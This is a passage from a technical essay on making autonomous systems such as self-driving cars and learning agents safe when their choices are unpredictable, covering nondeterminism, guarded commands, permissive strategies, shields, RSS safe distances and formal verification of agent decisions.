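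Rounding errors are tiny, so they mostly matter when the top tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Near ties are more likely to occur in long outputs. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, two runs of 1,000 tokens would differ somewhere 63% of the time.

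For an agent, one different word can lead to different actions. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 in which an agent had to add a method to Django, software for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. The model then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded. The runs split before either had used a tool, so tools can't have caused the difference. Tools could cause differences in other runs, for example through timing, so fixing the server's arithmetic wouldn't always make an agent repeatable.

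### Policies that change after testing

A developer may change a system after an operator has learned how it behaves. A reporter told the public radio station WRVO (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always used to let the other go first. The cars now behave more like human drivers. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a Waymo manager saying the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". It also describes a pedestrian who was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. He correctly guessed that the company had changed the programming.

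Neither report says whether Waymo retrained a neural network or rewrote some rules, but the result was the same for the pedestrian. Users of language models may get even less warning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may release a new version under the same model name without announcing it.

An operator could use a version number to see that old records may no longer apply, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out what the new version will do. A developer could avoid this problem by never changing the policy, but then its faults would remain, such as the needless braking in Tesla's cars.

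### The limits of checking a program in advance

No tool can correctly determine from a system's program, for every possible system, whether it will ever swerve. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem states that for any property of behavior that some programs have and others lack, no general procedure can correctly decide whether each program has it.

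The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If the swerve-checking tool existed, it could be used to do this. For any program *P*, one could write a new program that runs *P* in the background and swerves if and only if *P* stops. By checking whether the new program swerves, the tool would decide whether *P* stops, which Turing proved impossible to do for every program.

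The theorem is about a single procedure that works for all programs, so engineers can still analyse a particular one. If a system has a finite number of states, a computer can in principle check them all. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for a model of their drone, which had to find three objects and carry them to a deposit site within 900 seconds. The model had 116,191,709 states. Building it took about eight minutes, and checking a property took between five and fourteen. They found that the drone would complete its mission with a probability between 0.679 and 0.761, a range that comes from rounding the times in the model. The result holds for the model, but they had not yet proved that it holds for the drone itself.

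A real computer has a finite number of states, so the practical obstacle to predicting a car's choice is usually the number of cases to check. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. Checking them one by one at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

### When unpredictability is useful

Sometimes the designer wants the choice to be hard to predict. Suppose one guard has to protect two sites, worth 3 and 1. An attacker can watch the guard's habits for weeks before attacking one site. The attack fails if the guard is there and otherwise destroys the site. If the guard protects the first site with probability *p*, the expected loss is 3(1 − *p*) from an attack on the first site and *p* from an attack on the second.

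| Chance of guarding the first site | Expected loss if attacked: first site | Expected loss if attacked: second site | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If a guard always protects the more valuable site, the attacker can attack the other and cause a certain loss of 1. The guard does best to protect the more valuable site with the probability *p* that makes both sites equally attractive to the attacker, so 3(1 − *p*) = *p* and *p* = 0.75. The expected loss is then 0.75 whichever site is attacked. The attacker gains nothing from knowing both options and even the probabilities, as long as the day's draw stays secret. The benefit depends on choosing the right probabilities, since tossing a coin would be worse than always guarding the more valuable site.

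ARMOR, a scheduler that researchers at the University of Southern California built for Los Angeles International Airport, put this idea into practice in 2007. It randomised the places and times of police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and of dog patrols in the terminals, giving more weight to more valuable targets. The police could read the schedule once the computer had generated it, so it stayed uncertain only to outsiders.

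One objection is that it is hard to tell how well such a system works. Attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that the system works. The probabilities also depend on an estimate of each target's value. If the second site in the guarding game were really worth 2, a guard who still protected the first site with probability 0.75 would face an expected loss of up to 1.5, while the best probability, 0.6, would limit it to 1.2.

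A designer can also use randomness to keep a system's user from controlling it. In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) built a software agent that moved between computers on a network and collected the names of the people logged in. The agent could follow a circular route or pick each computer at random. One component chose between these policies by a fixed rule, and a second then randomly decided whether to keep that choice, switch to random travel or stop. Sanchis argues that the random step protects the agent from repeated outside command. This may be harmless in an agent that collects names, but a car's operator would reasonably want the car to obey a command every time.

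The case for making cars less predictable to pedestrians is stronger. Adam Millard-Ball, a researcher in urban planning, argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that people will step in front of self-driving cars once they know the cars always yield. Suppose a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to crossing at once and −1,000 to being hit. Crossing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the car won't stop is below about 1 in 1,000. Human drivers may be distracted or drunk, so the pedestrian can't be sure the chance is that low. If a car is certain to stop, crossing is always worthwhile, and traffic in a busy city could slow to a crawl.

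The change at Waymo partly supports this argument, since the manager quoted in The Wall Street Journal says that overly passive cars become disruptive and that assertiveness was necessary to expand in San Francisco. But it also raises an objection, because a company can make its cars less deferential without any random choice. SFist's *Your Waymo May Be Driving More Like a Human* (2025), for example, describes cars that begin to roll when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the crossing. A company may also leave people unsure whether they or the car will go first, but it can't reasonably leave them unsure whether the car will brake for somebody already in front of it.

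Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher, wants chance to decide who dies when a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. In Orange's *Randomness*, an interview about his book on the subject, he argues that neither a public vote nor a formula for the least bad outcome will be ethically flawless. If the car calculates who should die, it becomes a moral agent, and he thinks good and bad should remain purely human concepts. A random draw doesn't undo the harm, but it keeps the machine from making the moral judgement. He adds that the draw only has to look random to the people using the car.

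Grinbaum concedes that many people find lotteries unfair and mentions the reaction to random draws for university places in France. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* rejects the framing of a dilemma between two fixed outcomes because it doesn't fit the decision models that self-driving cars are likely to use. A car usually has only probabilities for what is in front of it and what will happen if it turns.

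I think the more serious objection, from an article in Vice, is that there is no value-free way to decide what the car should do, and a person has to choose what goes into the software. This applies to a lottery too, because someone must decide which options to include and how likely to make each one. If the car must hit either one person or five, an even draw kills three people on average, and a programmer who chooses it has decided that the difference between one death and five should not count.

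## Making every permitted action safe

If braking and swerving would both avoid a collision, an operator doesn't need to know which one the car will choose. The operator needs an assurance that every permitted action is safe. That assurance holds whichever permitted action the car takes, even if its policy is a neural network that nobody understands, picks actions at random, or has just been updated. It doesn't protect against misperception, because a car that misjudges the distance to an obstacle may work out the wrong permitted set.

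### Programs that may take any branch

Computer science had a version of this idea half a century ago. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, describes programs in which several instructions may be eligible at once and nothing settles which one runs. Each instruction has a condition attached, called a guard, and the computer may run any instruction whose guard is true. If no guard is true, the program aborts. One example sets *m* to the larger of two numbers:

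- if *x* ≥ *y*, set *m* to *x*
- if *y* ≥ *x*, set *m* to *y*

When the numbers are equal, either instruction may run, and both give the right answer. Another of his programs finds the position of the largest number in a list. If two numbers tie for largest, the program may return either position, so the result can vary, but either position is correct.

To check such a program, let *R* be the result we want, *B₁* to *Bₙ* the guards, and *S₁* to *Sₙ* the instructions. The weakest precondition *wp(S, R)* is the exact condition under which running *S* is certain to finish with *R* true. For the whole set of guarded commands, written *IF*, the rule is

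*wp(IF, R)* = (*B₁* or … or *Bₙ*) and, for every *i*, (*Bᵢ* implies *wp(Sᵢ, R)*)

At least one guard must be true, and every instruction that might run must lead to *R*. A single bad branch makes the program incorrect, however rarely the computer would take it.

A programmer can use the same rule to find the guards. Setting *m* to *x* gives the larger number only if *x* ≥ *y*, so that condition becomes the guard. A program with this one branch never gives a wrong answer, but it aborts when *y* is larger, so the programmer adds the second branch. An engineer can likewise work out when each of the car's actions avoids a collision, then check whether any situation leaves the car without a safe action.

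Dijkstra admits that he had to overcome some resistance before he took such programs seriously. On the hardware he was used to, a program behaving differently on two runs was a strong sign that the machine was faulty.

### The permitted set for braking and swerving

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle and reacts instantly. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. To swerve, it has to move 2 metres sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this takes √(2 × 2/5) = 0.89 seconds, during which the car travels 17.9 metres forward.

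These distances give a guard for each action. The car may brake if the gap to the obstacle is at least 25 metres, and it may swerve if the gap is at least 17.9 metres and the next lane is free. It must never hold its course all the way, because it would hit the obstacle.

| Gap | Next lane free | Next lane occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | brake or swerve | brake |
| 22 m | swerve | none |

With a gap of 30 metres and a free lane, the operator can't tell which action the car will take but knows it won't hit the obstacle. Two of the other cells leave only one permitted action, so the operator can also predict what the car will do, as long as it keeps to the permitted set. With a gap of 22 metres and an occupied lane, the permitted set is empty.

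Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while swerving distance grows in proportion to it. The two are equal when *v*²/16 = 0.894*v*, which gives *v* = 14.3 metres per second, or about 52 kilometres an hour. Below that speed, braking takes less distance, so it is safe whenever swerving is. At 10 metres per second, for example, the car needs 6.3 metres to stop and 8.9 to swerve. Above 14.3 metres per second, some gaps are long enough for the car to swerve but too short for it to stop, and the car then depends on the next lane being free.

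### Actions with uncertain results

The table assumes that braking always works as planned. To allow for failures, engineers use a **Markov decision process**, a model that gives the probability *P(s, a, s′)* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The car's choice of action remains nondeterministic, because the model assigns probabilities only to the outcomes of each action.

A program called a model checker can use this model to find the lowest and highest probability of a collision over all possible policies, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call the minimal and maximal values. The maximal value is 1 if the car has already collided and 0 if a collision is no longer possible. In every other state, it satisfies

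*Vmax(s)* = max over *a* in *A(s)* of the sum over *s′* of *P(s, a, s′)* · *Vmax(s′)*

The minimal value satisfies the same equation with "min" in place of "max".

Suppose that braking for an obstacle fails once in 1,000 times and swerving fails four times in 1,000 (invented figures), and that a route has ten obstacles. The chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.0%, if the car always brakes, and 3.9% if it always swerves. The risk under any other policy is between these two, even if the policy chooses at random or takes its earlier choices into account. An operator who accepts a risk of 5% therefore needs to know nothing about the policy, while one who accepts only 2% has to find out more about it or prohibit swerving.

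### Keeping as many safe actions as possible

If the highest probability is too high, the designer has to remove some actions. The simplest solution is to compute the safest policy and allow nothing else, but then the system has no alternative if an action it needs becomes unavailable. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) instead compute a **permissive strategy**, or multi-strategy, which allows several actions in a state. It is sound if every policy that follows it satisfies the required property, whatever the environment does.

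In one example, a robot has to reach the opposite corner of a square of four locations in at most five moves on average. When it moves east, a second robot may get in its way. Going south and then east takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east and then south takes five. Both routes meet the limit, so the permissive strategy allows either direction at the start and forbids only going back north after going south. If the limit is 16 moves, the strategy forbids nothing.

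Dräger and colleagues compare permissive strategies by assigning a penalty for forbidding each action, then looking for the sound strategy with the lowest total penalty. A designer can set a high penalty for forbidding an important action, such as braking in the car example. The researchers did this for an app that tracks share prices and obtained a strategy that always leaves it at least two data sources in case one fails. In another case, an investor could choose freely after an initial purchase and still expect at least 90% of the best possible profit.

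Finding the best permissive strategy takes longer than finding a single policy. For a model of the investor with 21,593 states, Dräger and colleagues needed 2.2 seconds to find a policy and 209 seconds to find the best permissive strategy. A second solver did not finish within five minutes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But a designer can stop the search early, because the solver produces a series of sound strategies, each more permissive than the last.

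The method also assumes exact probabilities. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) require only a range for each probability, such as a 0.1–0.5% chance that braking fails. Their permissive strategies satisfy the required property for every combination of probabilities within the ranges. They report that their method works on models with hundreds of thousands of states and leaves substantially more actions available than a single policy.

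### Shields

A **shield** enforces the permitted set while the system is running by removing or replacing actions that would break a safety specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, so it may try something dangerous.

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, it lets a safe choice through and replaces an unsafe one. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has already been trained, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

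The algorithm has four steps:

1. Engineers write down the safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, each as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them.
2. A program combines them into a game. In each turn, the environment makes a move and the system responds with an action. The environment wins if it can force a violation.
3. The program finds the winning region *W*, which contains every state from which the system can avoid a violation forever.
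4. In each state, the shield permits exactly those actions that lead to another state in *W*.

A state belongs to *W* only if the system has at least one action that keeps it in *W*, whatever the environment does. If the system starts in *W*, the shield therefore always has an action to permit, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, so opening it may add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield therefore acts before an overflow begins, by forbidding the valve to be opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

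The same reasoning changes the permitted set for the car. The earlier table assumes the car carries each action through to the end. Suppose instead that a shield makes a new decision every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2 metres, and the next lane is occupied. At a gap of 30 metres, the car may hold its course for one more step, because it will then have 28 metres and needs 25 to stop. At 26 metres, holding course would leave it 24 metres, too few to stop, so the shield permits only braking.

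Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of simulated task. In one, a car learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield, which took two seconds to compute, it never crashed and also learned faster. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the agent's performance unchanged. These were small problems with simple rules, so the results are better evidence that the method works as intended than that it is ready for a real car. The agent may also learn to rely on the shield, because if it still gets the reward whenever the shield replaces an unsafe action, it has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. In that case, the shield has to stay on after training.

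### Shields that allow some risk

A shield of this kind forbids any action that could lead to a violation, however small the chance. On a public road, that would rule out almost every action. Later researchers therefore designed shields that permit limited risk, but this is harder than it looks.

Suppose a detour sign sends the car down road A on half of its trips and road B on the other half. On either road, it can wait behind a slow lorry, which is safe, or overtake, which has a 2% chance of causing a crash. The owner accepts a crash risk of up to 1% per trip. Overtaking on only one of the roads, whichever it is, gives a risk of 1%, which is within the limit, but overtaking on both raises the risk to 2%.

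The car is now on road A and is about to overtake. If the shield allows overtaking on both roads, the total risk may be too high. If it forbids overtaking on road A, it interferes with a policy that would have waited on road B and was therefore safe. The shield observes only the current trip, so its decision can't depend on what the policy would have done on the other road. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that no shield can keep every policy within a risk limit without interfering with at least one safe policy.

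Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about what the policy would do elsewhere, and in their tests it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. A third type fixes one acceptable combination, such as overtaking only on road A, and blocks anything that would take the total risk over the limit. They also build shields that approach this third type step by step from records of earlier behavior. They report that these shields stay within the limit and allow significantly more than the alternatives, although they may need many records.

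With such a shield, the permitted actions can depend on what the car did earlier, because a risk already taken uses up part of the allowance. An operator who sees only the current situation may therefore be unable to list the permitted actions.

The designer of these shields must also know the probabilities in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the designer knows which results are possible. The agent acts under a shield and records what happens. After every 1,000 attempts at the task, a program uses the records to estimate a range for each probability and builds a new shield. The shield permits an action if the system can then stay safe for the next *h* steps with a probability of at least 1 − *θ*. In most of the tests, *h* was 100 and *θ* was 5%.

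If an action's chance of harm is somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield may block an action just because the agent has rarely tried it, and then the agent never collects the data that would show it to be safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and pick any action at random in 5% of its steps. This is reasonable for a simulated agent but would be hard to justify for a car driving near pedestrians.

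In one simulation, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of attempts. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4%. A shield given the true probabilities was about as safe, at 4.5%, but the agent earned more than twice as much reward with it (19.86 compared with 8.27). So lacking the true probabilities mainly reduced the agent's reward. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of attempts even though *θ* was 5%. The shield often had no action that met the limit. It also doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, so *θ* doesn't cap the total risk.

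### Safe distances and reachable sets

Engineers who design self-driving cars have their own versions of the permitted set. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns rules such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

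*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₁²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₁ the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* until then, and afterwards brakes at *b* or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The car behind may travel 10.25 metres before it responds and another 36.75 metres while it brakes, for a total of 47 metres. The car in front needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 22 metres.

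While the gap is larger than the safe distance, the planning software is free to choose what the car does. When the gap becomes too small, the car must brake at *b* or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. An operator can therefore check whether the car follows the rule without predicting which permitted action it will choose.

RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, which is weaker than ensuring that it is never in one. A car that brakes for a shadow and is hit from behind may still have complied with the distance rule, since the driver behind is supposed to leave enough room. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it may not reassure passengers, who can still be injured in such a crash.

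A more general method is to calculate a **reachable set**, which contains every position and speed a vehicle could have at a given time. Suppose another car in the next lane is moving at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3. The swerve in the running example takes 0.89 seconds. By then, the other car will be between 14.7 and 19.1 metres ahead of where it started. If this range, with the car's length added, never overlaps the space the swerve needs, the other car can't interfere during the swerve. This defines "next lane free" precisely, without predicting what the other driver will do.

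The range grows quickly with time, though. After three seconds, the other car could be anywhere between 25 and 73.5 metres ahead. A planner that must avoid the whole range would often have no room to change lanes in ordinary traffic. It can shrink the range by assuming that other drivers obey the speed limit and don't brake without reason, but then the guarantee fails if a driver breaks either assumption.

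### When the model is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on a model of the world. With a gap of 30 metres and an occupied lane, the car's permitted set contained only braking. If the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 33.3 metres to stop, so braking is unsafe too and the set should be empty. A reaction delay of just over a quarter of a second has the same effect, because the car had only 5 metres to spare under the original model.

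The swerve is even more sensitive to the model. After moving 2 metres sideways, the car still has a sideways speed of 4.5 metres per second, and it needs another 2 metres to lose that speed at the same rate. If there is no room for this and the car has to be driving straight again by the end of the first 2 metres, the manoeuvre takes 1.26 seconds and 25.3 metres of road instead of 17.9. The car then can't swerve within a 22-metre gap, even if the next lane is free.

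The shield algorithm makes the same dependence explicit. Alshiekh and colleagues count a state as a win for the system if the environment has done something the model rules out. This is a reasonable way to set up the game, since no shield can prepare for everything, but it means the proof offers no protection once the model turns out to be wrong.

An engineer can build the uncertainty into the model by calculating the braking distance for a wet road, using ranges as Huynh, Parker and Feng do, or updating the estimates from experience. Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that some model is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the situation, only a model of the situation can show which actions to allow.

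*Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) tries to avoid this by having the user list the unsafe actions directly. This takes less work, but the user still has to know that holding course at 20 metres per second becomes unsafe at a gap of 25 metres, which requires the calculation above. According to the paper, the list doesn't have to cover every situation because the agent can learn the rest. I don't think the paper's guarantee can cover unsafe actions missing from the list, since an agent that learns by trial and error may have to take one before it learns to avoid it.

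The model is harder to build for software agents, because no laws of motion describe what will happen when an agent runs a program on somebody else's server. Without one, a shield can still enforce simple rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, but it can't account for an action's later consequences the way the water tank's shield does.

### Cost and caution

The number of states grows very quickly as the model becomes more detailed. Suppose an engineer describes the car's surroundings with four quantities: its speed, its sideways position, the gap ahead and the position of a car in the next lane. If each has 100 possible values, there are 100 million states. Adding the position and speed of one more car brings the total to a trillion. Politowicz and colleagues therefore criticise shields like those of 2017 for needing computation that grows exponentially with the dimensions of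 the state and action spaces.

Designers can reduce the computation by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. The agent that controls the water tank has to learn how its energy use depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need this, so its game has only 602 states. Formulas such as the RSS distance avoid listing states. These simplifications work well when the safety rule involves only a few quantities, but they help less at a busy junction, where any of a dozen road users might matter.

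Caution also has a downside, and simulations by Brorholt and colleagues show how large it can be. They varied how many steps ahead the shield looks in the gravity task and in another where the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one. Both roads take 100 steps.

| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe attempts | Roads: reward | Roads: unsafe attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
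| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

On the risky road, the danger in any short stretch is small, so a shield that looked 50 steps ahead let the agent take it. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead covered the whole road and blocked it. In the gravity task, the agent kept getting safer as the shield looked further ahead, but ended up achieving very little. Somebody has to decide how much reward a given reduction in risk is worth, because that question has no technical answer.

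Overcaution can also create new risks. If a car keeps a very large gap in heavy traffic, other drivers may move into the gap, and the car then has to slow down again. Needless braking can cause the rear-end crashes described earlier. A model that includes only the obstacle ahead would leave out both problems.

### When no permitted action is left

In the running example, no action is permitted when the gap is 22 metres and the next lane is occupied. Dijkstra's programs abort in this situation, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second can't.

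The best way to deal with situations in which no action is safe is to keep the car out of them. If a bend, for example, limits its view to 22 metres and it can brake at 8 m/s², it can limit its speed to √(2 × 8 × 22) = 18.8 metres per second, so that it can always stop for a stationary obstacle within that distance. A shield generalises this by permitting an action only if a safe one will still be available afterwards, but it can do so only for the events in its model. If a crate falls off a lorry 22 metres ahead and the model doesn't include falling crates, the car may have no safe action even though it obeyed the shield. Adding falling crates to the model would force the car to stay far behind every lorry.

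Designers can also keep a fallback manoeuvre available at all times. Before the car starts each new part of its route, it plans a way to reach a safe state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, from the end of that part. If it can't find one, it doesn't start that part and carries out the previous fallback instead. The main planner can then be completely unpredictable, provided that the software that checks and carries out the fallback is reliable. This also makes the operator's job easier, because there is always one manoeuvre they know the car can fall back on.

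The fallback has to end somewhere safe, however, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on. It must also work when something has failed, so a plan to brake is no use if the brakes have failed. A software agent often has an easier fallback, which is to stop and ask its user, although stopping can do harm if the agent has moved only half of a company's records to a new system.

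If prevention and the fallback both fail, the system can take the least dangerous action available. Brorholt and colleagues use this rule when no action meets their limit. The shield then permits every action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best. For the car at 22 metres, full braking is better than holding course, even though neither avoids the collision, because braking reduces the speed at impact from 20 metres per second to √(20² − 2 × 8 × 22) = 6.9, which leaves 12% of the original kinetic energy.

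The comparison is harder if swerving would hit the car in the next lane at a lower speed, because different people are then at risk and, as with Grinbaum's lottery, somebody has to choose what goes into the software. If the designer ranks the actions in advance, the operator can also tell what the car will do, but is no longer assured that nobody will get hurt.

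## Verifying the rule by which the system chooses

With a gap of 30 metres and a free lane, a shield lets the car either brake or swerve but doesn't determine which it does. Engineers can also examine the policy and prove something about how it chooses. This works best when the policy is in a form that a program can check, so it affects how they build the system.

### Separating the decisions from the controls

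*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) separates a system's decisions from its controls. Ordinary control software reads the sensors and operates the steering and brakes, while a separate program, the **rational agent**, makes high-level decisions such as whether to change lane. The agent stores its beliefs and goals explicitly, and its plans have the same form as those of Izzo and colleagues: a trigger, a context and a list of actions. A belief is only an entry in the program's memory, such as "safe", and it may be false.

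Another component translates measurements into beliefs, so a drop in fuel pressure might become "thruster broken". The agent receives only the beliefs. Its choices therefore depend on a short list of statements, and a computer can try the combinations.

One of their agents is an adaptive cruise control, which drives at the speed limit while keeping a safe distance from the car in front. It has four possible inputs: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. Each is either present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A model checker runs the agent's actual code, supplies the possible combinations and follows every branch that results. Dennis and colleagues used it to prove that

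□(the car accelerates → the car believes "safe")

where □ means "at every moment" and the arrow means "only if". They also built a version that changes lanes, and proved that it moves right only if it believes the right is safe, and left only if it believes the left is safe. A car in the running example with this property would swerve only into a lane that it believed was safe.

The check includes some strange inputs, such as a driver who accelerates and brakes at the same time. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report this.

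### A satellite with a broken thruster

They report the computing resources needed to check a different agent, which controls a satellite in low Earth orbit. The satellite must move to the middle position in a line of satellites. It has three thrusters, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with two fuel lines, so it can switch lines if one bursts.

Dennis and colleagues first read the translating component's code to find every belief it could supply. There were four kinds: the satellite is close to a position, a thruster is broken, a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and a plan for reaching a position is available. The agent's options include requesting a plan, carrying it out, switching a fuel line and aborting the manoeuvre. After each action, the model checker tried the different combinations of beliefs that might come next, including those in which the action had failed.

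The researchers then stated their assumptions about everything outside the agent. One was that the agent eventually receives any plan it requests. Another was that if it carries out the plan, it eventually believes it has arrived. The table gives three of the results, all obtained on a laptop.

| Thrusters that may break | What the check proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | if both assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
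| *x* | the same, if switching lines also works and a breakage never forces an abort | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| *x*, *y* and *z* | if it receives a plan, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

The last result covers more failures but has a weaker conclusion. Dennis and colleagues couldn't extend the second result to all three thrusters because the extra conditions made the problem too large to check in reasonable time. They say the method is very slow and that this limits its scope. A car in traffic would need far more beliefs than this three-thruster system.

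The model checker still found situations that the team had missed when testing the agent in simulation and on physical model satellites. In one, the agent had already aborted when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that it had repaired broke again. The agent had no suitable plan for either situation, so the researchers added plans for them.

### What the proof adds, and what it leaves out

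A shield could keep the satellites from colliding by never letting them move, so showing that a satellite will eventually try to reach its position requires checking the policy. This check can also cover the reason for an action. A shield that permits a lane change permits it whether the car is overtaking or wandering, but one can prove that the agent changes lanes only when it has a goal or belief that justifies the change. The agent's explicit beliefs also help an operator predict its next action, at least when only one plan applies.

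The proof covers only the code that the engineers checked, so somebody has to run the check again if a developer updates the agent, whereas a shield keeps working whatever policy is behind it. The two also combine well. Dennis and colleagues built their cruise control on an existing proof, much like the one in RSS, that cars do not collide if they keep a certain distance. They showed that an agent with extra goals and the lane rules of the British Highway Code still obeys the distance rule, assuming that something else calculates "safe" correctly.

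Because of that assumption, the guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects. The usual safety claim is □ not-bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □ *B*(not-bad), where *B* means "the agent believes". The agent has a finite number of choices, but their possible effects are typically infinite, and any model of the world contains assumptions that a user may never notice.

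To draw conclusions about effects, an engineer has to add those assumptions explicitly. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it has seen the person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

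A car's decisions never fully determine their effects. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which checks a highway-driving program against formal obligations, notes that a car can't guarantee that another car won't hit it. A collision is therefore a possible consequence of every action the car could take, so the car can't fulfil the duty "do not collide" on its own.

### Choosing when every option is bad

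An agent that never chooses an action it believes is unsafe has no options when it believes every action is unsafe. Some of the same researchers therefore developed agents that rank bad options. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an **ethical policy** as a pair ⟨*E*, ≥⟩, where *E* is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them by how bad it is to break each one. The agent prefers the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious principles.

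Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The worst thing it can do is harm people, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. It may have up to four plans:

- land in an empty field, which breaks no principle
- land on an empty public road, which risks damage to property
- land in a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property
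- land in a field containing people, which risks harming them

At least one of these plans is available in 15 possible combinations. The researchers used model checking to confirm that the aircraft behaves as intended in every combination, for example that it lands on the road only if it has no empty field. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states the general property that the agent breaks a principle only if all its other options are worse. But the ranking as stated doesn't settle the choice if the only available plans are landing on the road and landing among the power lines, because both break the same principle.

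Proving that an agent follows its ranking doesn't show that the ranking is good. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed a simulated car that must sometimes hit one of three obstacles, each of which would do low, moderate or high damage to the car. By checking 25,465 states, they proved that the car chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate-damage obstacle if one is available. The proof is sound for the simulation, which is a simple grid with stationary obstacles. But on a real road, a pedestrian does less damage to a car than a wall does, so a car that followed this rule would hit the pedestrian rather than the wall.

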